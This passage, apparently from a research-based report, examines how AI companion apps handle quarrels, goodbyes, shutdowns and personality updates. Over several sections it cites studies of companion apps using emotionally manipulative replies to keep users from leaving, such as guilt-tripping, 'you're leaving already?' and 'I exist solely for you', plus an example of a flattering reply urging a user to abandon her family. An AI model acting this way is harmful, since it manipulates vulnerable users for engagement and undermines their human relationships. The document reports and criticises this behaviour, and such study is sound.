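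The cold reply to the second line treats her outburst as a breach of policy. In the sound reply, the companion refuses once, briefly, and gives an honest reason. It doesn't praise the sister, because it can't vouch for her good qualities. Some users' relatives do treat them terribly, and a companion that pushes everybody to reconcile would be as careless as one that condemns the family. Cheng and colleagues knew from readers' votes that the people in their scenarios were in the wrong, but a companion has no such votes to go by when a user is in a real quarrel.

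In the third line, the flattering companion sets itself up as a rival to everyone she knows. The cold reply is true, but it will probably hurt because it comes straight after an expression of trust. The sound reply states the same fact about being an AI more kindly and gives it a purpose. It doesn't promise to love her or to be there forever.

Including the last line is a judgement call. Plenty of people say bitter things after a family row without any thought of suicide, but she has said she has no one, and a plain question does little harm if the answer is no. The sound reply ends with that question because a second one would make it easy for her to skip the first. If she says yes, the companion should begin a crisis handover, which means moving her to human help. If she says no, it can ask what happened with her sister, and later whether there is anyone else she might talk to this week.

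She may well be angry at the second line and write, "So you're against me too." The companion can try to repair this rupture by saying, "I disagreed before I'd heard what happened, and I'm sorry. I still don't think they're all worthless. What did she say to you?" This apologises for the timing without withdrawing the disagreement. If she asks for agreement again, the companion should give the same answer, though it needn't repeat the full explanation every time.

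### What developers' rules ask for

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, covers a very similar case (OpenAI, 2025). A user feels like giving up on people and wonders whether to stop talking to all their friends, because their friends never understand. In the approved answer, the assistant sympathises, says that a short break can be fine, and suggests that friends who don't understand at first may still care. In the answer marked as a violation, the assistant tells the user to turn inward and focus on "what you already have here with me", much as in the flattering reply.

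That edition also bars the model from any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human ones. The ban has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch it off. In conversations about mental health, the model should acknowledge feelings, avoid pretending to know what the user is going through, and "never change or quit the conversation". The cold reply would do badly by this standard too. In one of OpenAI's examples of a violation, the model says it isn't a therapist and then gives a hotline number. In another, it says it isn't comfortable with the topic and changes the subject.

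The sound reply asks about suicide, while OpenAI's approved answer to the user who is giving up on friends does not. OpenAI has said it wants models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of risk, and asking about suicide would be one way to act on them.

OpenAI replaced this edition in December 2025 with one that added principles for users under 18, and published another on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new edition organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A companion does badly by this standard if it encourages a user to give up on everyone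 she knows.

Faithfulness to intent is harder to apply here, because she has explicitly asked for agreement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The flattering reply makes the first mistake, and a companion that answered "You don't really mean that" would make the second.

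The passage gives the example of an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it, and may help them think it through, but it should not treat its guess about what they will think later as a decision they have made. If the woman asks for help writing a message cutting off contact with her sister, the companion could suggest waiting until morning. If she still wants to write it, the companion should help.

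Mowshowitz considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The quarrel with the sister is a fairly easy case, since few people would defend calling everyone worthless. It would be harder if the user had set up a role-play in which her companion was a jealous boyfriend who hated her family, because she would have asked for the hostility and the companion would have to notice that she had stopped playing.

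Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue more than rules. The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 says that Claude can give emotional support to a person who relies on it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The sound reply also fits that description, so the two approaches lead to much the same reply here.

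Models don't always follow their written rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and the sycophantic GPT-4o update broke a rule that was already in force. Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. A test based on the quarrel example should therefore have the user ask for agreement many times, late in a long chat, after the companion has refused politely and the user has said that the refusal hurt.

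## How should a conversation or relationship with a companion end?

When a user says goodnight, a companion has little to do except say it back. Several popular apps have often done something else.

### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the window. In three sets of chat records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. Software can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that an engaged user is about to leave.

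The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
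| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. It leaves out Flourish, a wellbeing app the researchers had expected to behave well. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21%, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 20% it pressed the user for an answer. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described holding the user back (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%). Some replies used more than one tactic.

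De Freitas and colleagues treat these replies as a design choice, and most of the apps have a motive for them, since they earn more when people stay longer. But the audit can't show where the behaviour came from. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character may beg people to stay because its writer made it jealous or because the model learned from fiction in which lovers beg. Either way, the company can change the behaviour, and Flourish's score suggests that a companion doesn't need such replies.

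### Do the pleas work?

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

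| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" seems to refer to the number of messages, which was almost zero to begin with. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds to the conversation.

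Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why participants stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After the chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

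The experiment probably isn't a good guide to how long such replies would keep someone talking at home. Participants said goodbye because they were told to, not because they needed to get to bed or meet a friend. The "one more thing" reply is also an unfinished thought, and most people would ask what the thing was whether or not they felt manipulated. In a third experiment, this reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but that result may not apply to someone who has talked to a companion for a year.

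The last column of the table is the most worrying, because the teaser kept people longest but made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral goodbye did. Users may react badly to a companion that grabs or whines, but they don't seem to mind the teaser, so companies can't rely on complaints to learn that they should remove it.

None of these studies measured suicidal thoughts. Replies such as "I exist solely for you" are still worrying, because someone who already feels like a burden may take them to mean that they are now hurting the companion too. After the main experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had reminded them of a former partner who threatened suicide if they left. A companion should never suggest that it will suffer or die if the user goes, because some users have heard that threat from a person and because it presents death as a way to keep someone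 from leaving.

Occasionally a companion should briefly delay a user who is leaving. "Goodbye, and thank you for everything" may be an ordinary farewell, or it may come from someone planning suicide. If the earlier conversation gives any reason for concern, the companion should ask, "Before you go, are you having thoughts of suicide?" The question looks a little like the teaser, and an auditor might count it as pressure to respond. But the companion isn't withholding anything to make the user curious, and if the answer is no, it should say goodnight and stop.

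### When the system closes the chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. Jackson (2025) reported in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’* that Claude was to do this only at the user's request or, as a last resort, when a user stayed abusive or kept asking for something seriously harmful after several attempts to redirect them. Claude was not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

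After Claude ends a chat, the user can't add to it but can edit an earlier message and try again, reread old conversations or open a new chat straight away. Anthropic added the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, although the company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

Anthropic's feature for ending chats still existed in late 2026, but fewer of its rules were public. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has given "some Claude models" the ability to end conversations with abusive users in its own chat app. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for successive models. The instructions for Claude Fable 5 told it to give one warning before ending a chat, but the published instructions for its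 successor, Fable 5.1, don't mention ending chats.

When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it replied that the rules were in a part of its instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. It described trying to redirect the user several times, then giving a clear warning, and ending the chat only if the abuse continued. The part of its answer that Willison quotes doesn't mention users at risk. The exception for them may well still apply, but it is too important to leave unpublished.

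Willison's comparison is also relevant to ordinary goodbyes. According to an automated summary of the changes, Fable 5.1's published instructions no longer include explicit rules against inviting the user to continue talking. Those rules, too, may have moved to the unpublished part.

An exception for people at risk works only if the system recognises them. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be frightened and tearful, but may also be drunk, furious and insulting, and a model could detect the insults but miss the risk.

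A warning can also give the user a chance to disclose a crisis. The companion could say, "If the insults continue, I'll close this chat. You can open a new one straight away. If something is badly wrong tonight, tell me and I'll stay." Some users may learn that mentioning suicide keeps the chat open, but this seems a minor problem, since a false claim only leads to more rudeness towards a piece of software.

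### Does an apology soften a rejection?

Most people would add an apology to a message like that. Research on rejection between people suggests that this can backfire.

In *When Saying Sorry May Not Help* (2017), the psychologist Gili Freedman and colleagues found that people often apologize when they try to write a kind rejection. But people who read rejections with an apology reported feeling more hurt than people who read similar rejections without one. In another experiment, group members rejected participants face to face. Participants then chose how much hot sauce one of those members, who they knew disliked spicy food, would have to eat. Participants who had received an apology chose a larger amount.

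Freedman and colleagues argue that an apology pressures the rejected person to say that everything is fine before they feel that it is. People who watched recordings of rejections thought that someone who got an apology would feel obliged to express forgiveness.

The experiments covered minor rejections, mostly by strangers, and nobody has repeated them with a companion that a user loves. The apologies they tested were for the rejection itself, much like a companion saying "I'm sorry, but I have to end this", whereas a companion that later apologises for a clumsy remark is admitting a mistake. The safest reading is that a companion ending a conversation or relationship should say plainly what is happening and why, without asking the user to understand or forgive it.

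In an earlier paper, Freedman and colleagues argued that a clear rejection usually hurts less than silence or a vague answer, because the person at least knows they have been rejected. A companion would make a similar mistake if it replied ever more slowly and coldly until the user gave up. A company might prefer this to an awkward announcement, but users would have to work out for themselves that the relationship had ended.

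### How therapists end treatment

Psychotherapists have rules for ending relationships with people who may depend on them. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should stop treatment when a patient no longer needs it, isn't likely to benefit or is being harmed by it. They may also stop if the patient threatens them. In most cases they should first discuss the ending with the patient and suggest other sources of help.

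For *Do All Therapists Do That When Saying Goodbye?*, also published in 2017, John Norcross and colleagues asked expert therapists from different schools what they do at the end of a successful treatment. The experts largely agreed on preparing the patient for the ending, talking about how both patient and therapist feel about it, reviewing what the patient has achieved and discussing how the patient will cope with future difficulties. Like the #chatsafe guidelines, this shows what experienced people recommend, but not whether patients who get such an ending do better.

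A companion can borrow the preparation, the review and the plan for coping from therapy. It shouldn't copy therapists' talk about their own feelings, because a companion that says how much it will miss the user is close to the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues counted as manipulation. Therapy is also supposed to end once the patient is better, while a companion app normally sells a subscription with no planned end. If the app closes, the user may have made no progress towards managing without it.

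### When the company shuts the service down

Soulmate, an AI companion app, closed in 2023. Users learned they had only a week left with their companions, Al-Sibai writes in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw people discussing the closure online and thought of studying it. She had ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American.

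Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described a complicated loss, both emotional and technological, and spoke of it as a literal or metaphorical death. Syracuse University quotes one user who wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created," but also reports that a few people were merely disappointed.

Many users talked with the companion itself to work out how to face the ending. Most also saved its personality in some form so they could recreate it on another platform. Others found support in forums from people who had also lost a companion. The 58 respondents were volunteers who cared enough to answer during the shutdown, so their answers can't show what share of Soulmate's users grieved.

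The maker of Moxie, a small talking robot for children, announced in late 2024 that the company was closing. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study by Cagiltay and colleagues, who found that the sudden end placed emotional and technical burdens on families. Users of companion apps usually have to make sense of the loss themselves, but Moxie's closure left parents to explain to a child why a friend had stopped talking, while also finding out whether the robot could still do anything. Cagiltay and colleagues called for planned endings with clear communication, a chance for emotional closure and some way to preserve continuity.

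Continuity and closure can conflict. A copy of the old conversations may help someone remember a companion, but they may also spend months using it to try to bring the companion back.

The most direct evidence on notice comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, also summarised by Do and colleagues. People who were warned before an immersive interaction with an AI ended felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly, and the benefit was larger for those who were more attached. The experiment tested the warning itself, whereas a comparison between users of a well-run app and a badly run one would also reflect many other differences between them. But it measured feelings of loss after an experimental interaction, so it doesn't establish how much notice people need after a year with a companion, or whether notice prevents suicidal thoughts.

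Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that two Chinese companies responded differently when new rules against services that encourage emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen shut its companion feature that day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before it deleted them.

The extra time didn't always help. One Doubao user, who had written her own characters for storytelling, tried the sister app but gave up because it had advertisements and her characters kept slipping out of role. Another had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her ex-boyfriend. She moved her data, then paid for a new version on a third platform, but neither replacement felt the same. She had already noticed that the original was making her cling to the past.

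These are a few people's accounts, and the reporter was looking for grieving users. Comparing Doubao's users with Qwen's would be more informative, because the same rules forced both companies to act on the same date. That comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of notice, since the two apps may have attracted different people.

### A loss without a clear ending

The family therapist Pauline Boss uses the term *ambiguous loss* for a loss without a clear ending, because the lost person is partly still there. She distinguishes two forms. A missing soldier is physically gone, but his family keeps him in mind because he may return. A wife with advanced dementia is physically present, but her husband may feel that the person he married has gone. Both families can find it hard to grieve, since grieving seems to mean giving up on someone who is or may be alive.

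A companion whose manner has changed resembles the second case, because it still answers under the same name and picture. A companion whose service has closed is more like the first if the user has saved their conversations and hopes to revive it elsewhere. Other people may also think the loss is silly. Psychologists call grief that others don't recognise *disenfranchised grief*, and it can leave someone with nobody to talk to just after they have lost their usual listener.

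Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), all at the MIT Media Lab, used these ideas in *"Death" of a Chatbot* to study how people describe losing a companion. They collected posts from five Reddit communities and kept 307,717 after removing deleted and empty ones. A language model flagged 86,551 of these as possibly about a loss or ending, and the researchers analysed about 800 by hand.

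The findings are based on the 800, while the larger numbers describe the collection the researchers searched. The 86,551 is a doubtful count of posts about endings. In a random test sample of 500 posts, the researchers found 50 about endings. The model flagged 68, of which 41 were correct, so about 40% of its flags were wrong. It also flagged 13.6% of the sample but 28% of the full collection, a gap too large to be chance. If 10% of the full collection is about endings, as in the sample, the true number is closer to 31,000.

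### How beliefs about the loss shape grief

After the same change, some people grieved, some looked for a fix and others didn't much care. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that their reactions depended on what they thought had happened.

Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company's software. When they blamed the company, they often believed the real companion was intact but trapped, and kept trying to free it. When they thought the companion itself had changed, they were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. People who used human terms, such as "soulmate" or "she", tended to describe stronger grief than people who complained about a faulty service.

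Whether people believed the loss was final mattered in a similar way. Those who did were more likely to move on, while someone who thinks a loss is reversible has a reason to keep trying to undo it. One user repeatedly loaded old letters and memories into new chats, only to watch the companion "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Some users who spoke of a companion's death also spoke of its reincarnation on another platform, so their words alone did not reliably show whether they thought the loss was final.

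The link between hope and repeated repairs may partly reflect who posts, since people who have accepted the loss have no reason to ask for a fix. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they saw single posts and did not follow people over time. Their study therefore can't establish that telling users a loss is final would help them recover, although the idea is worth testing.

They also found that people who chose to leave seemed to reach a sense of closure more often. One person set rules that included "no looking for a replacement character" and made sure not to face the ending alone. Another, who had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, left to live more fully offline. Having a choice may have made these endings easier, but people may also choose to leave once they feel ready. If so, an "end this relationship" button wouldn't have the same effect for a user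 who isn't ready.

### Four design principles

Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned their findings into four principles, with mock-up screens in which the companion is a small cloud:

- **Closure instead of ambiguous loss.** Endings should be explicit, and users should be able to choose them.
- **Restoration instead of rumination.** The app should leave room for grief and also turn the user's attention to the rest of their life.
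- **Practice instead of artificial intimacy.** Role-play should have clear limits and prepare people for real conversations.
- **Relatedness instead of dependency.** The app should help users build relationships with people.

Nobody has tested the principles or the screens with users. The second principle has the clearest basis in earlier work, a model of bereavement in which people alternate between facing a loss and getting on with life. It also fits what O'Connor and Kirtley say about brooding.

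The first is harder to defend in its strongest form, because Boss herself is sceptical of closure. Her 2021 book is called *The Myth of Closure*, and she argues that people can learn to live with an ambiguous loss without resolving it. A company can remove some ambiguity by stating what has happened to the software, but it can't decide when a user has finished grieving.

Some of the screens could also do harm. In one, after a user with social anxiety manages to contact a friend, the app invites them to consider ending their connection with the companion. Users could easily learn that they will lose their companion if they see friends. In another, the companion proposes the ending and says of the user's new skills, "they leave with you, not with me." The line is kind, but the companion is still telling one user that it is leaving, which is the AI event most like targeted rejection. Researchers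 testing such screens should check for distress as well as closure.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise that some users have no human relationships to turn to. Some had told only their companion about their sexuality, gender identity or mental health. Advising these users to "reach out to a friend" may be useless or even unsafe, and it would be better to suggest a peer group or a helpline with relevant experience. They also propose that companies assess the likely effects of an ending beforehand, introduce changes gradually and let users export their conversations in a readable format.

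### Short messages after a crisis

Suicide prevention researchers have tested a simple way to keep in touch with people after a period of intense support. *Caring contacts* are short, friendly messages sent to people after a suicidal crisis, usually by the service that treated them. The sender asks for nothing in return.

Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published the best-known trial in 2001. They followed 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or a suicidal state and had not continued with treatment. They randomly assigned 389 of them to receive 24 short letters over five years and 454 to receive none. In the letters, the staff said they hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear from the person.

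Over the first two years, 1.8% of the people who got letters died by suicide (7 deaths), compared with 3.5% of those who didn't (16 deaths). With numbers this small, a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the result substantially. The difference shrank in later years.

Other trials have had mixed results. Gregory Carter and colleagues sent eight postcards over a year to Australian patients who had been in hospital after self-harm. About the same proportion of people returned to hospital after harming themselves again as among patients who weren't sent postcards, but they had roughly half as many repeat episodes. A later meta-analysis by Nancy Skopp and colleagues found fewer suicide attempts after a year of caring contacts, but no clear effect on deaths or hospital visits. Caring contacts are cheap and seem reasonably promising, but they aren't a proven way to prevent suicide.

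Applying these trials to a companion that has closed is a considerable stretch. Motto and Bostrom's patients had been in a hospital, and the letters came from someone who had met them. They could write back and get an answer from a person. Most companion users haven't had a suicidal crisis and may never have dealt with anyone at the company.

A caring contact should also come from a named person. If a message arrives in the companion's name a month after the closure, the user may conclude that the companion still exists somewhere, which would make the loss more ambiguous. A caring contact can also look almost identical to the "we miss you" emails that companies send to win back departed customers, so as well as naming a person, it should contain no offer, no link to a new product and no invitation to return.

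### A shutdown from announcement to aftermath

Imagine a companion app with 200,000 weekly users that will close on 30 June. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that is about 300 people in an ordinary week. The rate could be quite different on a companion app, but the company should assume that some users will be in crisis when they read the closure announcement, however it is worded.

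| When | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Announces the date and the reason, says that the closure is final, and stops taking new users and payments | Evidence for giving notice, from Kim and colleagues' experiment. Weaker evidence for stressing finality, from Reddit posts. The three months are a guess. |
| April and May | Lets users download their conversations | Evidence that people want this, from Soulmate. None that it helps them recover. |
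| June | Has the companion mention the date at the start of a chat and offer to plan for July | Analogy with ending therapy |
| Last week | Offers a goodbye that users can skip, with no pleas to stay | Analogy with therapy for the goodbye. Experimental evidence that pleas hold people back. |
| 30 June | Closes at midday and leaves a page with helplines | Judgement. Friends and services are easier to reach by day. |
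| July to the following June | Sends short messages to users who asked for them | Trials with patients after a crisis, applied here by analogy |

The announcement should answer the questions the Reddit users were left to guess at. It could read: "This service will close on 30 June and will not reopen. We can no longer afford to run it. Nothing you said or did caused this." The company should call the closure final only if it is. If it is trying to sell the app, it should say so, because a surprise revival in August would teach users to wait for another.

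The company should make the announcement, rather than the companion. If a user learns the news from the character she loves, in its usual affectionate voice, it may sound like a break-up. Once she knows, the companion can talk about it with her, but should always give the same facts as the company.

In June, she writes, "I can't go on without you." This may or may not be a figure of speech, so the companion asks whether she is having thoughts of suicide. If she says yes, it starts a crisis handover while it is still available to help. If she says no, it can ask what she usually talks to it about at night, and who or what might help with those things in July. It might suggest that she tell one person about the closure beforehand, so somebody knows why she is upset.

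On the last evening, the companion can recall a few things the user has done and thank her for the conversations. It shouldn't say that it is dying or that it will be waiting for her somewhere. One of the Doubao users told her companion on their last day, "No matter what, I will find you again." If a user says this, the companion can answer, "I'm an AI, and I won't be anywhere after tomorrow. I'd like you to ring your sister at the weekend, as you planned." This answer may disappoint her, but it doesn't promise a reunion.

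A month later, a member of staff messages her: "It's been a few weeks since the service closed, and we hope you're doing all right. You don't need to reply, but a person will read it if you do." The company must make sure a person does read the replies, since somebody may well write back that they are suicidal. A company that closes because it has run out of money may have no staff left by then, so before its last day it would need to pay a crisis service to take over the messages.

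## What happens when an update changes a companion's personality?

After an update, users have to work out whether they are still talking to the same companion, whereas a shutdown at least makes it clear that something has ended.

### Replika's update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka, the company behind Replika, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without telling them first.

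*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the update, companions that used to flirt back answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote that they felt sexually rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

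Luka had applied the same rule to everyone, but each user experienced it as a personal rejection by their partner. Only subscribers had access to erotic role-play, but people with free accounts also complained that their companions' personalities had changed.

### Is it still the same companion?

De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction as *identity discontinuity*, the sense that the companion is no longer the one the user knew. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memories or desires. Relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases judge in much the same way. If users judge companions similarly, they could feel that an update has replaced their companion even if it preserved every stored memory.

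A personality change matters much only if users feel close to the companion. The researchers asked 101 members of Replika communities on Reddit to rate several relationships. They felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and more supported by it. Only close family ranked higher. These users also felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands, so they were probably more solitary than most people.

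In another survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). However, they expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing a favourite app. Replika's chief executive helped to post the survey in the company's official channels, so it probably attracted loyal users.

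### Posts before and after the update

The team then collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people had written in Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

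Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%. There was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain the increase.

The posts are good evidence that the update upset many users, but they are weaker evidence about mental health and little help in estimating how many users became suicidal. The software searched for a list of phrases that included both "I feel alone" and "I want to die". Even after the update, it found five times as many posts about refunds as posts containing those phrases. When two of the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, although 32 of those blamed the change to Replika.

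### Imagined updates

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. In one, with 320 users, the companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected the user's attempts to spend time together. Half the participants also read that they could go back to the original.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning without a way back (out of 100) | Expected mourning with a way back |
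|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter when the companion had turned cold, but mourning remained higher than for an unchanged companion. When nothing had changed, the option doubled mourning. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. A company should therefore offer a way back after changes that users will notice, but not after every bug fix.

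The other experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements to the companion. Expected mourning was 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language. It rose to 40 when the companion could talk to thousands more people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that both new versions were technically more capable. Engineers may therefore see a change as only an upgrade even when it makes users feel less special.

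Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, we can conclude that the scenarios caused the differences in answers. But people were predicting their feelings about an update that hadn't happened, and the experiments didn't measure suicidal thoughts. Average mourning for a companion that turned cold was only around the middle of the scale. That fits a newer study of personality updates, which *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) sums up as "some users respond with grief".

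### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI reported that newer models by then had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also leaves out anyone without a subscription who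 would have chosen GPT-4o if they could.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed in the API, the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models, so some users could still reach it. But on 17 February, Wu reports, OpenAI withdrew the API version that tracked ChatGPT, and the most recent fixed version left dated from November 2024. Anyone who rebuilt a companion through the API was then talking to an older GPT-4o.

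OpenAI is also withdrawing the API versions of GPT-4o. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the oldest version would be withdrawn on 23 October. By then, campaigners were asking the company to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

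This ending is very drawn out. Users also learned from the model's return in August 2025 that protest could bring it back. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied grieving Reddit users and found that those who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to undo it.

### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user, for whom the character Rui existed only in that model, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

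Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. The link with rights language is not very surprising, because Lai's definition of it included talk of choice and consent. The strongest result, for posts with words like "forced", is based on 31 posts.

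Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% described it as irreplaceable (a post could have two reasons). Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, despite the notice. This doesn't show that notice is useless, because campaigners can also organise around an announced date. Speakers of other languages were upset too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes a Japanese user who compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning after losing it.

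Both hashtag studies leave out anyone who grieved in private or moved on. They show why campaigners objected but can't show what share of GPT-4o's users were distressed or whether any were in danger.

### Thirty disruptions compared

Researchers need to compare many updates to learn which features of an update do the harm. Do and colleagues made such a comparison in September 2026. They define a *disruption* as a change by the company that alters or ends users' existing relationships with a companion. They started with 79 apps that each had at least a million downloads, then searched separately for services that had closed, and found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

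| What changed | Disruptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion, model or service disappeared | 11 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o |
| The model behind the companion changed | 4 | Character.AI introduces a model called PipSqueak 2 |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika loses erotic role-play |
| Users could talk less, or keep less of what was said | 7 | Chai limits visible chat history to 14 days |
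| Rules narrowed what users could talk about | 5 | Character.AI restricts romantic chats for teenagers |
| One way of reaching the companion closed | 2 | SpicyChat leaves Apple's app store |

Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the disruptions, money or company strategy for 11, and technical development for 5. One disruption had two reasons.

Two researchers independently scored every disruption as high or low on four risk factors. They used only facts a company could know by the time of the change, so that it could score its own plans the same way.

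| Risk factor | A disruption scores high if | High scores, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | it removes or severely restricts something through which users kept up the relationship | 22 |
| Population vulnerability | it directly affects people already known to be more vulnerable, such as children | 9 |
| Communication deficit | the company didn't adequately explain beforehand what would change and when | 20 |
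| Transition-support deficit | the company offered no practical help, such as exported conversations, the old model for a while or a chance to say goodbye | 22 |

Soulmate's closure shows why communication and transition support are scored separately. The company gave a week's notice, which earned it a low score for communication, but it offered no transition support.

### Separating a jump from a trend

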